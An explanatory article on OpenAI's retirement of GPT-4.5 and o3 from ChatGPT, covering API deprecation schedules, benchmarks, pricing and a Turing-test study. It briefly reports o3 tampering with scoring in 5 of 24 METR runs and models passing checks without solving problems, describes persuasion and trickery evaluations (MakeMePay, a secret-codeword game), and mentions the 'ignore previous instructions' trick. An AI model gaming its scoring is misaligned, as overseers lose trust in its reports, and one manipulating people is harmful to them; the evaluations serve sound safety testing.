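# OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT

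## What it means to retire a model from ChatGPT

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that it would remove two older models, GPT-4.5 and o3, from the product. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* scheduled the removal of GPT-4.5 for 27 June and o3 for 26 August. GPT-4.5 has since been removed, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, and so has o3, according to Park (2026) in *OpenAI Retired o3 From ChatGPT Today*.

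o3 is a reasoning model: OpenAI trained it to work through intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-4.5 is a more conventional chat model that replies straight away. By May 2026 neither was ChatGPT's main model. GPT-5.5 had that place, and only paying users could still reach the older two, through a settings menu. To see what those users lost, one has to separate the app from the models that run inside it.

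### The model and the product

ChatGPT is a service that people use through a website or an app, and a model is the part of it that writes the answers. As OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. During training, the model predicts the next word in a vast amount of text, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the predictions. The first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Two models with different weights will differ in their knowledge, style and mistakes, even if the same company trained them a few months apart.

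ChatGPT combines a model with other features, such as web search, file analysis, image generation, memory of earlier chats, and the user's standing instructions. OpenAI can replace the model without changing these features, so a user may see no change in the app and still get rather different answers.

The default model is the one ChatGPT uses when the user doesn't choose one. In mid-2026, OpenAI said this was GPT-5.5 for everyone. When GPT-6 arrived in October, the default differed by subscription. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list GPT-6 Luna for the Free and Go plans and GPT-6 Sol for the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans.

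Users who want a different model can choose one from the model picker, a menu of the models available to them. The selection depends on their plan and, in a company or university, on the administrator. The current picker also lets users set how much the model thinks before it answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

Older models can stay in the menu for a while as legacy models, which users can still select but which OpenAI no longer updates. For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5 in November 2025, paying subscribers could still choose GPT-5 from a legacy list for three months. In June 2026 OpenAI listed o3, o3 Pro and GPT-4.5 among the legacy models for Enterprise and Edu workspaces, but members saw them only if an administrator had turned on legacy access.

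Retirement is the next step, when OpenAI removes the model from the picker and users can no longer choose it. Users on the free plan did not have GPT-4.5 or o3 in their menus that spring, so the two dates did not affect them.

A model's name only roughly identifies what has been retired. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the app's voice and image features stayed the same. They used a similar base model but, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, were different models from the text version that users lost.

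### Why ChatGPT and the API have separate timetables

OpenAI also sells access to its models through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model and get answers back. A shop's customer-service bot or a researcher's test script may run on an OpenAI model without using ChatGPT. OpenAI bills for the API separately, charging developers by how much they use, while ChatGPT users pay for a subscription or nothing.

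A model can therefore leave either ChatGPT or the API and stay in the other. o3 left ChatGPT in August 2026 but keeps working in the API until 11 December. GPT-4.5 left the API first, on 14 July 2025 according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and ChatGPT subscribers kept it for most of another year. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* shows that OpenAI retired GPT-5.5, the main model at the time of the May notice, from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026 and left API access unchanged.

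The two timetables probably exist because removing a model affects ChatGPT users and API developers differently. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can switch an old conversation to a newer model, and the user's next message still gets a reply. A program that uses the API specifies a model by name, so if that model has stopped running, requests fail until somebody changes the program. The developer may also have spent weeks checking that the old model's answers were good enough for customers, and has to repeat those checks with the new one.

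The API offers snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of a model that developers can choose so that its behaviour stays consistent. OpenAI's *o3* page shows that the plain name "o3" points to the snapshot o3-2025-04-16.

A model's behavior in ChatGPT can change while its name in the menu stays the same. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at its standard setting, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. The same update mistakenly shortened the time at the extended setting, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. Between those two changes, the company rewrote the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational.

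Developers who want their model to change along with ChatGPT can use the API name "chat-latest", which follows the latest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* recommends using other models for finished products.

The two timetables are easy to confuse. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a Plus subscriber could not understand why the model had vanished when the documentation gave its shutdown date as 10 August. That date applied to a version of GPT-5.2 in the API. The subscriber's better complaint was that they also could not find GPT-5.2 Thinking in the menu, although a ChatGPT help page had promised it to Plus and Pro users for 90 days after the launch of GPT-5.5 Thinking.

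### How much notice OpenAI gives

For the API, the rules are in writing. OpenAI puts every API model in one of three states:

- **Active:** developers can use the model, and OpenAI has announced no end date.
- **Deprecated:** OpenAI has announced the end date, and the model keeps working until then.
- **Shutdown:** the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API.

When OpenAI deprecates a model, it announces that the model will be removed. It emails the developers who are using the model and adds the model to a public list with a suggested replacement. The time between the announcement and the removal is the notice period.

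OpenAI uses "deprecated" and "sunset" inconsistently. Its ChatGPT help page described GPT-4o as "deprecated" on 13 February 2026, the day users lost access to it, although under the API definition a model is deprecated before it is shut down. The API documentation of August 2026 used "sunset" for the moment of shutdown, while the May notice for ChatGPT used "sunset period" for the time before removal.

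How long a deprecated API model keeps working depends on its type. The minimums below apply unless safety or compliance concerns require faster removal.

| Kind of API model | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally available | 6 months | o3: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| Specialised variants and image generators | 3 months | gpt-5.2-chat-latest: 8 May to 10 August 2026 |
| Previews | Can be as short as about 2 weeks | computer-use-preview: 22 April to 23 July 2026 |

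A specialised variant is a version of a general model adapted for one use, such as coding or long research tasks. A preview is an early release of a model, and OpenAI advises businesses not to depend on one unless they can switch at short notice. Previews have sometimes remained available well beyond the minimum notice period. The preview in the table had three months' notice, as did GPT-4.5, which OpenAI only ever offered as a preview in the API.

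The six-month notice rule looks less firm. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the API on 14 January 2027. Both seem to be generally available models, so three months' notice is half the published minimum, and OpenAI's deprecations list doesn't explain the shorter period. Developers who plan around six months should probably treat it as the usual case and keep checking the list.

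OpenAI's release notes and help pages from the first half of 2026 give no minimum notice period for retiring a model from ChatGPT. OpenAI came closest to setting one in *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the announcement that gave GPT-5 its three months as a legacy model. It promised there to communicate future sunset periods clearly and "with plenty of advance notice". It did not specify how much notice, and the periods that followed varied. GPT-4o users had 15 days, from the announcement on 29 January 2026 to the removal on 13 February. GPT-4.5 users had 30 days and o3 users had 90.

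### What happens to old chats and custom GPTs

When OpenAI retires a model from ChatGPT, users keep their conversations with it, which usually continue on a newer model. On 11 March 2026, for example, OpenAI removed three versions of GPT-5.1: Instant, which answers quickly; Thinking, which reasons first; and Pro, which reasons for longer. Existing chats with GPT-5.1 Instant moved automatically to GPT-5.3 Instant, those with GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and those with GPT-5.1 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro. All three retired versions remained in the API.

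A successor model can continue a chat that another model helped write because it receives the conversation as text. Each time the user writes, ChatGPT sends the model the earlier messages along with the new one. A user halfway through a novel or a long analysis keeps everything written so far, but what the new model adds may not match it in tone or quality. OpenAI warns that outputs may differ when people continue older chats.

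Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a user has set up with particular instructions and files, also move automatically to the closest current equivalent when their model is retired. The author of a custom GPT doesn't have to rebuild it, but wrote and tested its instructions with the old model, and may have worded them to suit details of that model's behavior, such as how literally it followed a format. Park lists developers of custom GPTs among the people burdened by o3's removal, because they had to rework what they had built.

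OpenAI sometimes removes a model from ordinary chats before removing it from custom GPTs. GPT-4o stayed available in custom GPTs for Business, Enterprise and Edu customers until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI had removed it from ordinary chats. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from both at the same time. It says it also removed GPT-4.5 from both on 26 June, a day before the date in the notice. Users could continue their old GPT-4.5 chats with GPT-5.5.

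On 11 September 2026 OpenAI said it planned to retire custom GPTs themselves on all plans and move them to plugins, which combine reusable instructions with connections to other apps. In late October it stopped affected Enterprise workspaces from creating new custom GPTs. Existing ones keep working until a retirement date that depends on the plan and workspace.

### Losing access is different from deleting the model

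Retiring a model is usually final for the user, but taking its name off a menu does not affect its weights, which are files on the developer's computers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* points out that a retirement feels like a deletion but almost never is one.

OpenAI's record shows that removing a model from ChatGPT does not necessarily mean deleting its weights. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought it back after complaints, which it could not have done without the weights. GPT-5.1 remained available through the API after it left ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its API shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning computing power reserved for them. This does not prove that OpenAI will keep every model permanently, and its May 2026 notice did not mention the weights of GPT-4.5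 or o3. Some other developers have explicitly promised to keep their models' weights.

Developers can fine-tune certain models in the API, which means training them further on their own examples. When OpenAI shuts down one of these models, it shuts down the fine-tuned versions on the same schedule. A developer who wants the same specialised behaviour has to rebuild it on a newer model.

People can keep using a model without depending on its developer only if its weights are public. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for people to run on their own machines, and it cannot recall downloaded copies. It has never published the weights of GPT-4.5 or o3. The public has had no ordinary way to use GPT-4.5 since June 2026, whether or not OpenAI still holds its weights.

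## GPT-4.5 from its release to its removal from the API, February to July 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a research preview, to find out what the model was good for. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI called it its "largest and best model for chat yet". Developers with paid API accounts and subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it that day. Plus and Team subscribers were to follow the next week, and Enterprise and Edu customers the week after.

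According to Quartz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had wanted to release GPT-4.5 to Plus and Pro subscribers at the same time but was "out of GPUs", the chips that train and run its models. He called the model "giant" and "expensive". By mid-April OpenAI had decided to stop selling it to developers, and cost was a major reason.

### The bet on pretraining

OpenAI described two ways of making models more capable. One is to pretrain a larger model on more text with more computing power, which OpenAI calls scaling unsupervised learning. The other is to train reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, which it already sold. GPT-4.5 took the first approach. OpenAI expected a larger pretrained model to know more, write better and understand more of what users meant, without working through intermediate steps.

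Scaling laws, which are regularities researchers have found in how models improve as they grow, gave it grounds for that expectation. They are usually power laws, in which a model's error in predicting the next word is proportional to the training compute raised to a small negative power. If the power is −0.05, for instance, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Progress is therefore predictable but requires more and more compute.

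The laws describe next-word prediction, and a lower error doesn't necessarily make a model much more useful. But GPT-4 was dramatically more capable than earlier models when it came out in March 2023, and its success strengthened the belief that far more size and computing power would produce a far better model, according to Lee (2025) in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*. Yet every model OpenAI released over the next two years was smaller than GPT-4, according to the blogger tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI publicly returned to building larger models for the first time since GPT-4.

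It is hard to say how much bigger GPT-4.5 was than OpenAI's earlier models, because OpenAI declined to give its size or the computing power used to train it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). The closest figure comes from the system card, a report on testing and safety published on launch day, in which OpenAI (2025) reported a more than tenfold improvement in computational efficiency over GPT-4. That figure does not reveal the size of either model.

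OpenAI also changed the training that followed pretraining. As with GPT-4o, it trained GPT-4.5 on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of the model's own answers, but it added new techniques for training a large model on data derived from smaller ones. OpenAI credited these techniques with improving the model's understanding of nuance and making its conversation more natural. In OpenAI's example, a user wrote about having a hard time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 replied with a few sympathetic sentences and asked whether the user wanted to talk or needed a distraction, while the reply OpenAI showed for comparison was a numbered list of six pieces of advice. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that difference came from the model's size.

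### What OpenAI measured at launch

The clearest gain was in factual knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are plainly worded but hard to answer, GPT-4.5 got 62.5% right, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it answered falsely, was 37.1%, against 61.8% for GPT-4o. The two figures add up to almost 100% for each model, so both must have answered nearly every question. GPT-4.5 therefore seems to have made fewer errors almost entirely because it knew more, rather than because it admitted when it didn't know.

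A second test, PersonQA, consists of questions about people whose details are public. GPT-4.5 was 78% accurate with a hallucination rate of 19%, compared with 28% and 52% for GPT-4o. o1's hallucination rate was similar to GPT-4.5's, at 20%, but it was only 55% accurate.

OpenAI also had people compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to the same queries. The testers preferred GPT-4.5 on 63.2% of professional queries, 57.0% of everyday ones and 56.8% of creative ones. A score of 50% would mean no difference, so the improvement was modest. GPT-4.5 did better on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models. It led several categories soon after its release, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*, though Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, tied for first place overall.

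In maths and most science and coding tests, GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o and lost to o3-mini, a much smaller reasoning model, here at its highest thinking setting:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition maths for strong school students | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
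| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance programming jobs with real payouts | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |

The gap is widest on AIME, where problems take many steps and an early error makes the final answer wrong. A model that answers immediately has little chance to catch its errors, however much text it was trained on.

SWE-Lancer is the exception among the coding tests. GPT-4.5 completed jobs worth $186,125 on it, about twice as much as o3-mini. Some of the jobs require the model to write code, and others to choose the best of several proposals from engineers. GPT-4.5 succeeded on 20% of the writing tasks and 44% of the choosing tasks, so part of its strength was in judging other people's work.

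The coding scores depend heavily on the prompts and tools used with the model, so they should be read with some caution. In February, OpenAI reported a score of 61.0% for o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified, which it described as the best internal performance. In April, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* listed the same model at 49.3%, which is still well above GPT-4.5's score.

OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". It also reported that GPT-4.5 scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research (OpenAI's agent for long web research tasks) on most of its tests for dangerous capabilities. METR, an independent evaluator, tested an earlier version and estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of around 30 minutes with 50% reliability.

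GPT-4.5 outperformed other models in some areas, including persuasion. In a simulated game called MakeMePay, it played a con artist, and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model OpenAI tested. It often asked for only $2 or $3, so OpenAI's deep research model collected more money overall. In a similar game, GPT-4.5 tricked GPT-4o into using a secret codeword 72% of the time. The victim in both games was a language model, so neither result shows how well GPT-4.5 could persuade a person.

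Current models are so far ahead of these scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis includes none of the table's tests in its 2026 index for ranking models.

### What the results did to the bet

Opinions of the launch depended mostly on what people had expected. tmychow thought OpenAI's launch video served the model badly because it showed that the improvements over GPT-4o were small and that a far cheaper model could beat GPT-4.5. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" and thought its qualities did not justify its running cost.

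GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every test in OpenAI's comparison, so the evidence does not show that more pretraining had stopped working. A power law predicts small gains for large increases in compute, and reasoning had meanwhile become a cheaper way to get larger gains on the tests that drew most attention. OpenAI's next steps fit this reading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that OpenAI got better returns from extra post-training but could not readily scale it up to GPT-4.5's level of compute at the time. Post-training covers the stages after pretraining, in which models learn to reason, among other things.

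OpenAI had presented the two approaches as complementary. It expected models like GPT-4.5 to become the foundation for stronger reasoning models. If they did, a launch-day comparison with o3-mini would understate GPT-4.5's value.

### The Turing test

Conversation was supposed to be GPT-4.5's strength. The best independent evidence on this is a set of Turing tests from early 2025, which Jones and Bergen (2026) describe in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In this game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. This is harder for the machine than the version with a single witness, because the interrogator can compare it directly with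 a real person.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes before naming the human. The analysis covered 1,023 rounds, with a median length of eight messages.

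The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they added some background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to act as a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. As a check on the interrogators, they used ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in some games. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human, so guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

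| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the actual human. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B about as often as they picked the actual human.

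Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate halved, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that this does not undermine the result, because any AI system needs some instructions and a language model with none would fail trivially by revealing that it is an AI. That seems fair, but the comparison with people was not quite even. The researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, while the human witnesses had no script. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

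Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a stock trick such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few did. The study is good evidence that GPT-4.5 could pass for a stranger in a short, casual chat. It is much weaker evidence of the model's intelligence, and Jones and Bergen suggest reading the test as a measure of humanlikeness.

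The researchers later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games to see whether more time would help the interrogators. OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, and it won 59% of its games. It is unknown whether GPT-4.5 would have matched its earlier 73% in the longer games.

### What it cost

API customers pay by the token, a chunk of text often a little shorter than a word, and the rate is higher for text the model writes (output) than for text they send (input). OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists the model at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, compared these prices with those of OpenAI's other models on launch day. OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to its lineup in April. The last column gives the price of a request with 10,000 input tokens, roughly a long report, and 1,000 output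 tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $75.00 | $150.00 | 90 cents |
| o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | 21 cents |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | 3.5 cents |
| GPT-4.1 | $2.00 | $8.00 | 2.8 cents |

GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output. It accepted the same kinds of input and had the same limit of 128,000 tokens on how much text it could process at once. A business that handled a million such requests a month would have paid $900,000 instead of $35,000, which is hard to justify for answers that testers preferred about 60% of the time. For someone who sent a few difficult prompts a day, the difference was small, and many of the people who later protested seem to have used the model this way.

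### Three months' notice

OpenAI wrote in the launch announcement that GPT-4.5 was not a replacement for GPT-4o, and that the company was still deciding whether to keep offering such a compute-intensive model in the API while it built future ones. Developers whose products got unique value from GPT-4.5 could send feedback to help OpenAI decide.

On 14 April 2025, 46 days after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for developers and announced that it would turn off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July. It named GPT-4.1 as the replacement, saying it offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost and latency" (response time). OpenAI also promised to carry the creativity, writing quality, humour and nuance that developers liked in GPT-4.5 into future API models.

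OpenAI's case was plainly right on cost. GPT-4.1 could also take in up to a million tokens at once, and its knowledge ran to June 2024 instead of October 2023. The case was weaker on performance, going by OpenAI's own numbers. GPT-4.1 was clearly better at competition maths, with 48.1% on AIME against 36.7%, and at fixing software, with 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified against 38.0%. (OpenAI's text overstated the second lead as 26.6 points instead of 16.6.) But GPT-4.5 kept a small lead on GPQA and SWE-Lancer. OpenAI also listed six measures of instruction following, and GPT-4.5 led on five and tied on the sixth. For example, it scored 43.8% to GPT-4.1's 38.3% on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model makes proper use of what a user told it earlier in a conversation. None of the categories OpenAI reported covered writing quality.

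Developers complained about this in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed* (2025). One wrote that they didn't need better coding and wanted a model that understood a request the first time. Another used GPT-4.5 to teach young people, which required an encouraging tone and accurate marking in physics and maths, and had found no other model that could do both. The same user compared the removal to a guitar maker taking away a vintage instrument because a new one had done better on benchmarks. Several argued that benchmarks didn't measure what was good about the model, since only people can judge whether it has understood what somebody meant. These are the views of enthusiasts who chose to post, but OpenAI's instruction-following scores partly support them.

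Not everyone objected to the removal. One developer was sad to see the model go but was already reluctant to use it because of the expense. Others suggested that OpenAI raise the price instead, perhaps doubling it, and let those who valued GPT-4.5 pay.

A higher price could have solved the problem if OpenAI was short of money. If it was short of chips, a higher price would have helped only by driving customers away, which would have freed GPUs to serve other models or train new ones. Altman's remark at the launch suggests that the shortage was of chips, as does OpenAI's own talk of balancing current models against future ones. One participant in the forum thread paraphrased the position of Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, as "Sorry guys, we need those GPUs back."

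Many users noticed the plan only in June, when OpenAI emailed a reminder to developers who were still using the model. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the email spread on X as if it were news. Ben Hyak, co-founder of the AI-monitoring company Raindrop.AI, called the removal "tragic" and said that GPT-4.5 and o3 were the models he used most. Another user asked what GPT-4.5's purpose had been all along. OpenAI told VentureBeat that the removal date had been in place since April and that it had no plans to remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT.

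OpenAI shut off API access to GPT-4.5 on 14 July as scheduled. ChatGPT subscribers could still use it. One developer on the forum complained that OpenAI evidently had enough computing power for a million ChatGPT users but none for people who wanted to build products.

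## o3 from its preview to its price cut, December 2024 to June 2025

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024, two months before it released GPT-4.5, but did not add o3 to ChatGPT until 16 April 2025. That was two days after it told developers that GPT-4.5 would leave the API. Unlike GPT-4.5, o3 was trained to reason, an approach that was then producing faster progress. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of general capability rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning.

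### How a reasoning model works

A reasoning model starts with pretraining, as GPT-4.5 did. The main difference comes afterwards, in reinforcement learning, where the model practises on problems and the training process rewards good results. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as with a maths question that has a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. The usual method goes roughly as follows:

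1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, writing out its working and a final answer each time.
2. A program checks each final answer.
3. The training process adjusts the weights so that working of the kind that led to correct answers becomes more likely.
4. The model moves on to other problems, and the cycle repeats a great many times.

OpenAI has not published the problems or rewards it used for o3. It wrote in o3's system card that this training teaches its reasoning models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Models can also learn to pass the check without solving the problem. When METR asked o3 to speed up a piece of code, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

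o3 writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before replying. ChatGPT shows the user a summary of this reasoning instead of the full text. GPT-4.5 replied without this step.

A model does a similar amount of computation for every token it writes, so a long chain of thought makes an answer expensive even if the reply is short. API customers pay for those hidden tokens at the output price. At launch, o3 cost $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work. The table applies those prices to the earlier GPT-4.5 example of 10,000 input tokens and a 1,000-token reply.

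| Hidden thinking | Input and reply | Thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 cents | 0 cents | 14 cents |
| 2,000 tokens | 14 cents | 8 cents | 22 cents |
| 20,000 tokens | 14 cents | 80 cents | 94 cents |

The same request cost 90 cents with GPT-4.5. o3 was much cheaper per token, but a hard question could still cost as much.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both the computing power for reinforcement learning and the amount of thinking per answer about tenfold, and still saw clear gains.

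### The December 2024 preview

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream at the end of a 12-day series of announcements. It invited researchers to help test the model's safety but did not release it. Willison noted during the stream that o3 scored 96.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 83.3% for o1, and 87.7% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 78.0% for o1.

The ARC-AGI-1 result was more surprising. This test consists of puzzles that people find easy and language models had found very hard. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT models had progressed only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, tried o3 on 100 private puzzles with two levels of computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives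 these results:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Total tokens | Total cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute | 6 | 33.5 million | $2,680 | 75.7% |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | 87.5% |

Each attempt took about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the higher score came from making 171 times as many attempts and not from longer ones. The extra 12 or so correct puzzles cost roughly $38,000 each, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. (The dollar figures use the price OpenAI later set for o3-pro, since the preview was not for sale.)

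ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to unfamiliar tasks. It did not consider o3 artificial general intelligence, because the model still failed some very easy puzzles.

The other striking result was on FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours. OpenAI said o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models scored around 2% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes initial alarm at the score and consulting Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's main developer at Epoch AI, who expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But it concludes that people had read too much into the score. FrontierMath requires only a final answer that a computer can check, whereas the Olympiad requires full proofs.

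In January 2025 the FrontierMath result became part of what Fortune (2025) called "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". OpenAI had paid for the test. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and acknowledged that it had not explained the relationship clearly enough. OpenAI also has exclusive access to some of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. This was a good reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

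### The release of 16 April 2025

OpenAI released o3 together with o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model. Plus, Pro and Team subscribers got both on the day of release, and Enterprise and Edu customers were due to get them a week later. The new models immediately replaced o1, o3-mini and o3-mini-high in the subscribers' model menu.

o3 and o4-mini were OpenAI's first reasoning models that could use all of ChatGPT's tools, including web search, file analysis, image generation and the programming language Python. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach them when a tool would help as well as how to use it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model can search for data from utilities, write a program that makes a forecast, draw a graph and explain the main factors. If the first search turns up little, it can try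 another.

Tool use was not new, as Willison pointed out in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, but using tools within the chain of thought seemed to improve results significantly. A likely reason is that the model gets the result of a search or calculation while it is still working and can change its approach before it replies.

The released o3 could also reason about images. Given a blurry or upside-down photo of a whiteboard, it could rotate the picture or zoom in on part of it while working out an answer. The December preview had handled only text.

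### Whether the released o3 matched the preview

ARC Prize tested the released o3 within a week, and it scored well below the preview. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low thinking setting and 53% at medium. At medium, o3 returned no answer for seven of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%, compared with the preview's 76% and 88%.

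The high setting might have come closer, but ARC Prize could not get a usable score because o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but the answers that came back first were more often correct, so the 37 were probably easier than average. ARC Prize's Mike Knoop said the attempt had used up a test budget of more than $50,000, according to Gary Marcus's *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*. Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, found the released model's score impressive but far from what OpenAI had advertised.

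OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the previewed and released versions of o3 were different models. The preview could use more computing power per answer than the released version. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. It had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI-1, and had tuned that model for chat and other product uses.

Epoch AI found a similar gap on FrontierMath. In results published on 18 April, o3 solved about 10% of the problems, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed in December. Both o4-mini, at 15% to 19%, and the older o3-mini did better than o3. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more thinking time or better supporting software. It also thought the two tests had used different versions of the benchmark, which had grown from 180 problems to 290. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said in the December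 livestream that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that OpenAI's Wenda Zhou had also explained, in a livestream in the week of the April launch and before Epoch AI published its results, that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use.

The December scores may still have been accurate. ARC Prize ran the puzzle test itself, and differences in compute and problems could explain the FrontierMath gap. But Marcus's complaint is still reasonable, because OpenAI demonstrated one model and sold a weaker one under the same name. The FrontierMath gap also seems to have been unusual, since most of the GPQA scores that developers reported closely matched Epoch AI's own results.

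### o3's scores and today's

The released o3 was still the strongest model available by some measures. Epoch AI ranked it first of the 107 models it then tracked. o3 has since fallen to 88th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *o3-pro*. The table compares o3's scores in Epoch AI's listings with the best scores there in late 2026.

| Test | What it measures | o3 | Best in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
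| ARC-AGI-1 | Grid puzzles | 61% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles | 7% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 82% | 97% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition maths | 84% | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 20% | 55% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 62% | 83% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 49% | 94% |
| METR time horizon | Length of task a model completes half the time | 2 hours | 17 hours 25 minutes |

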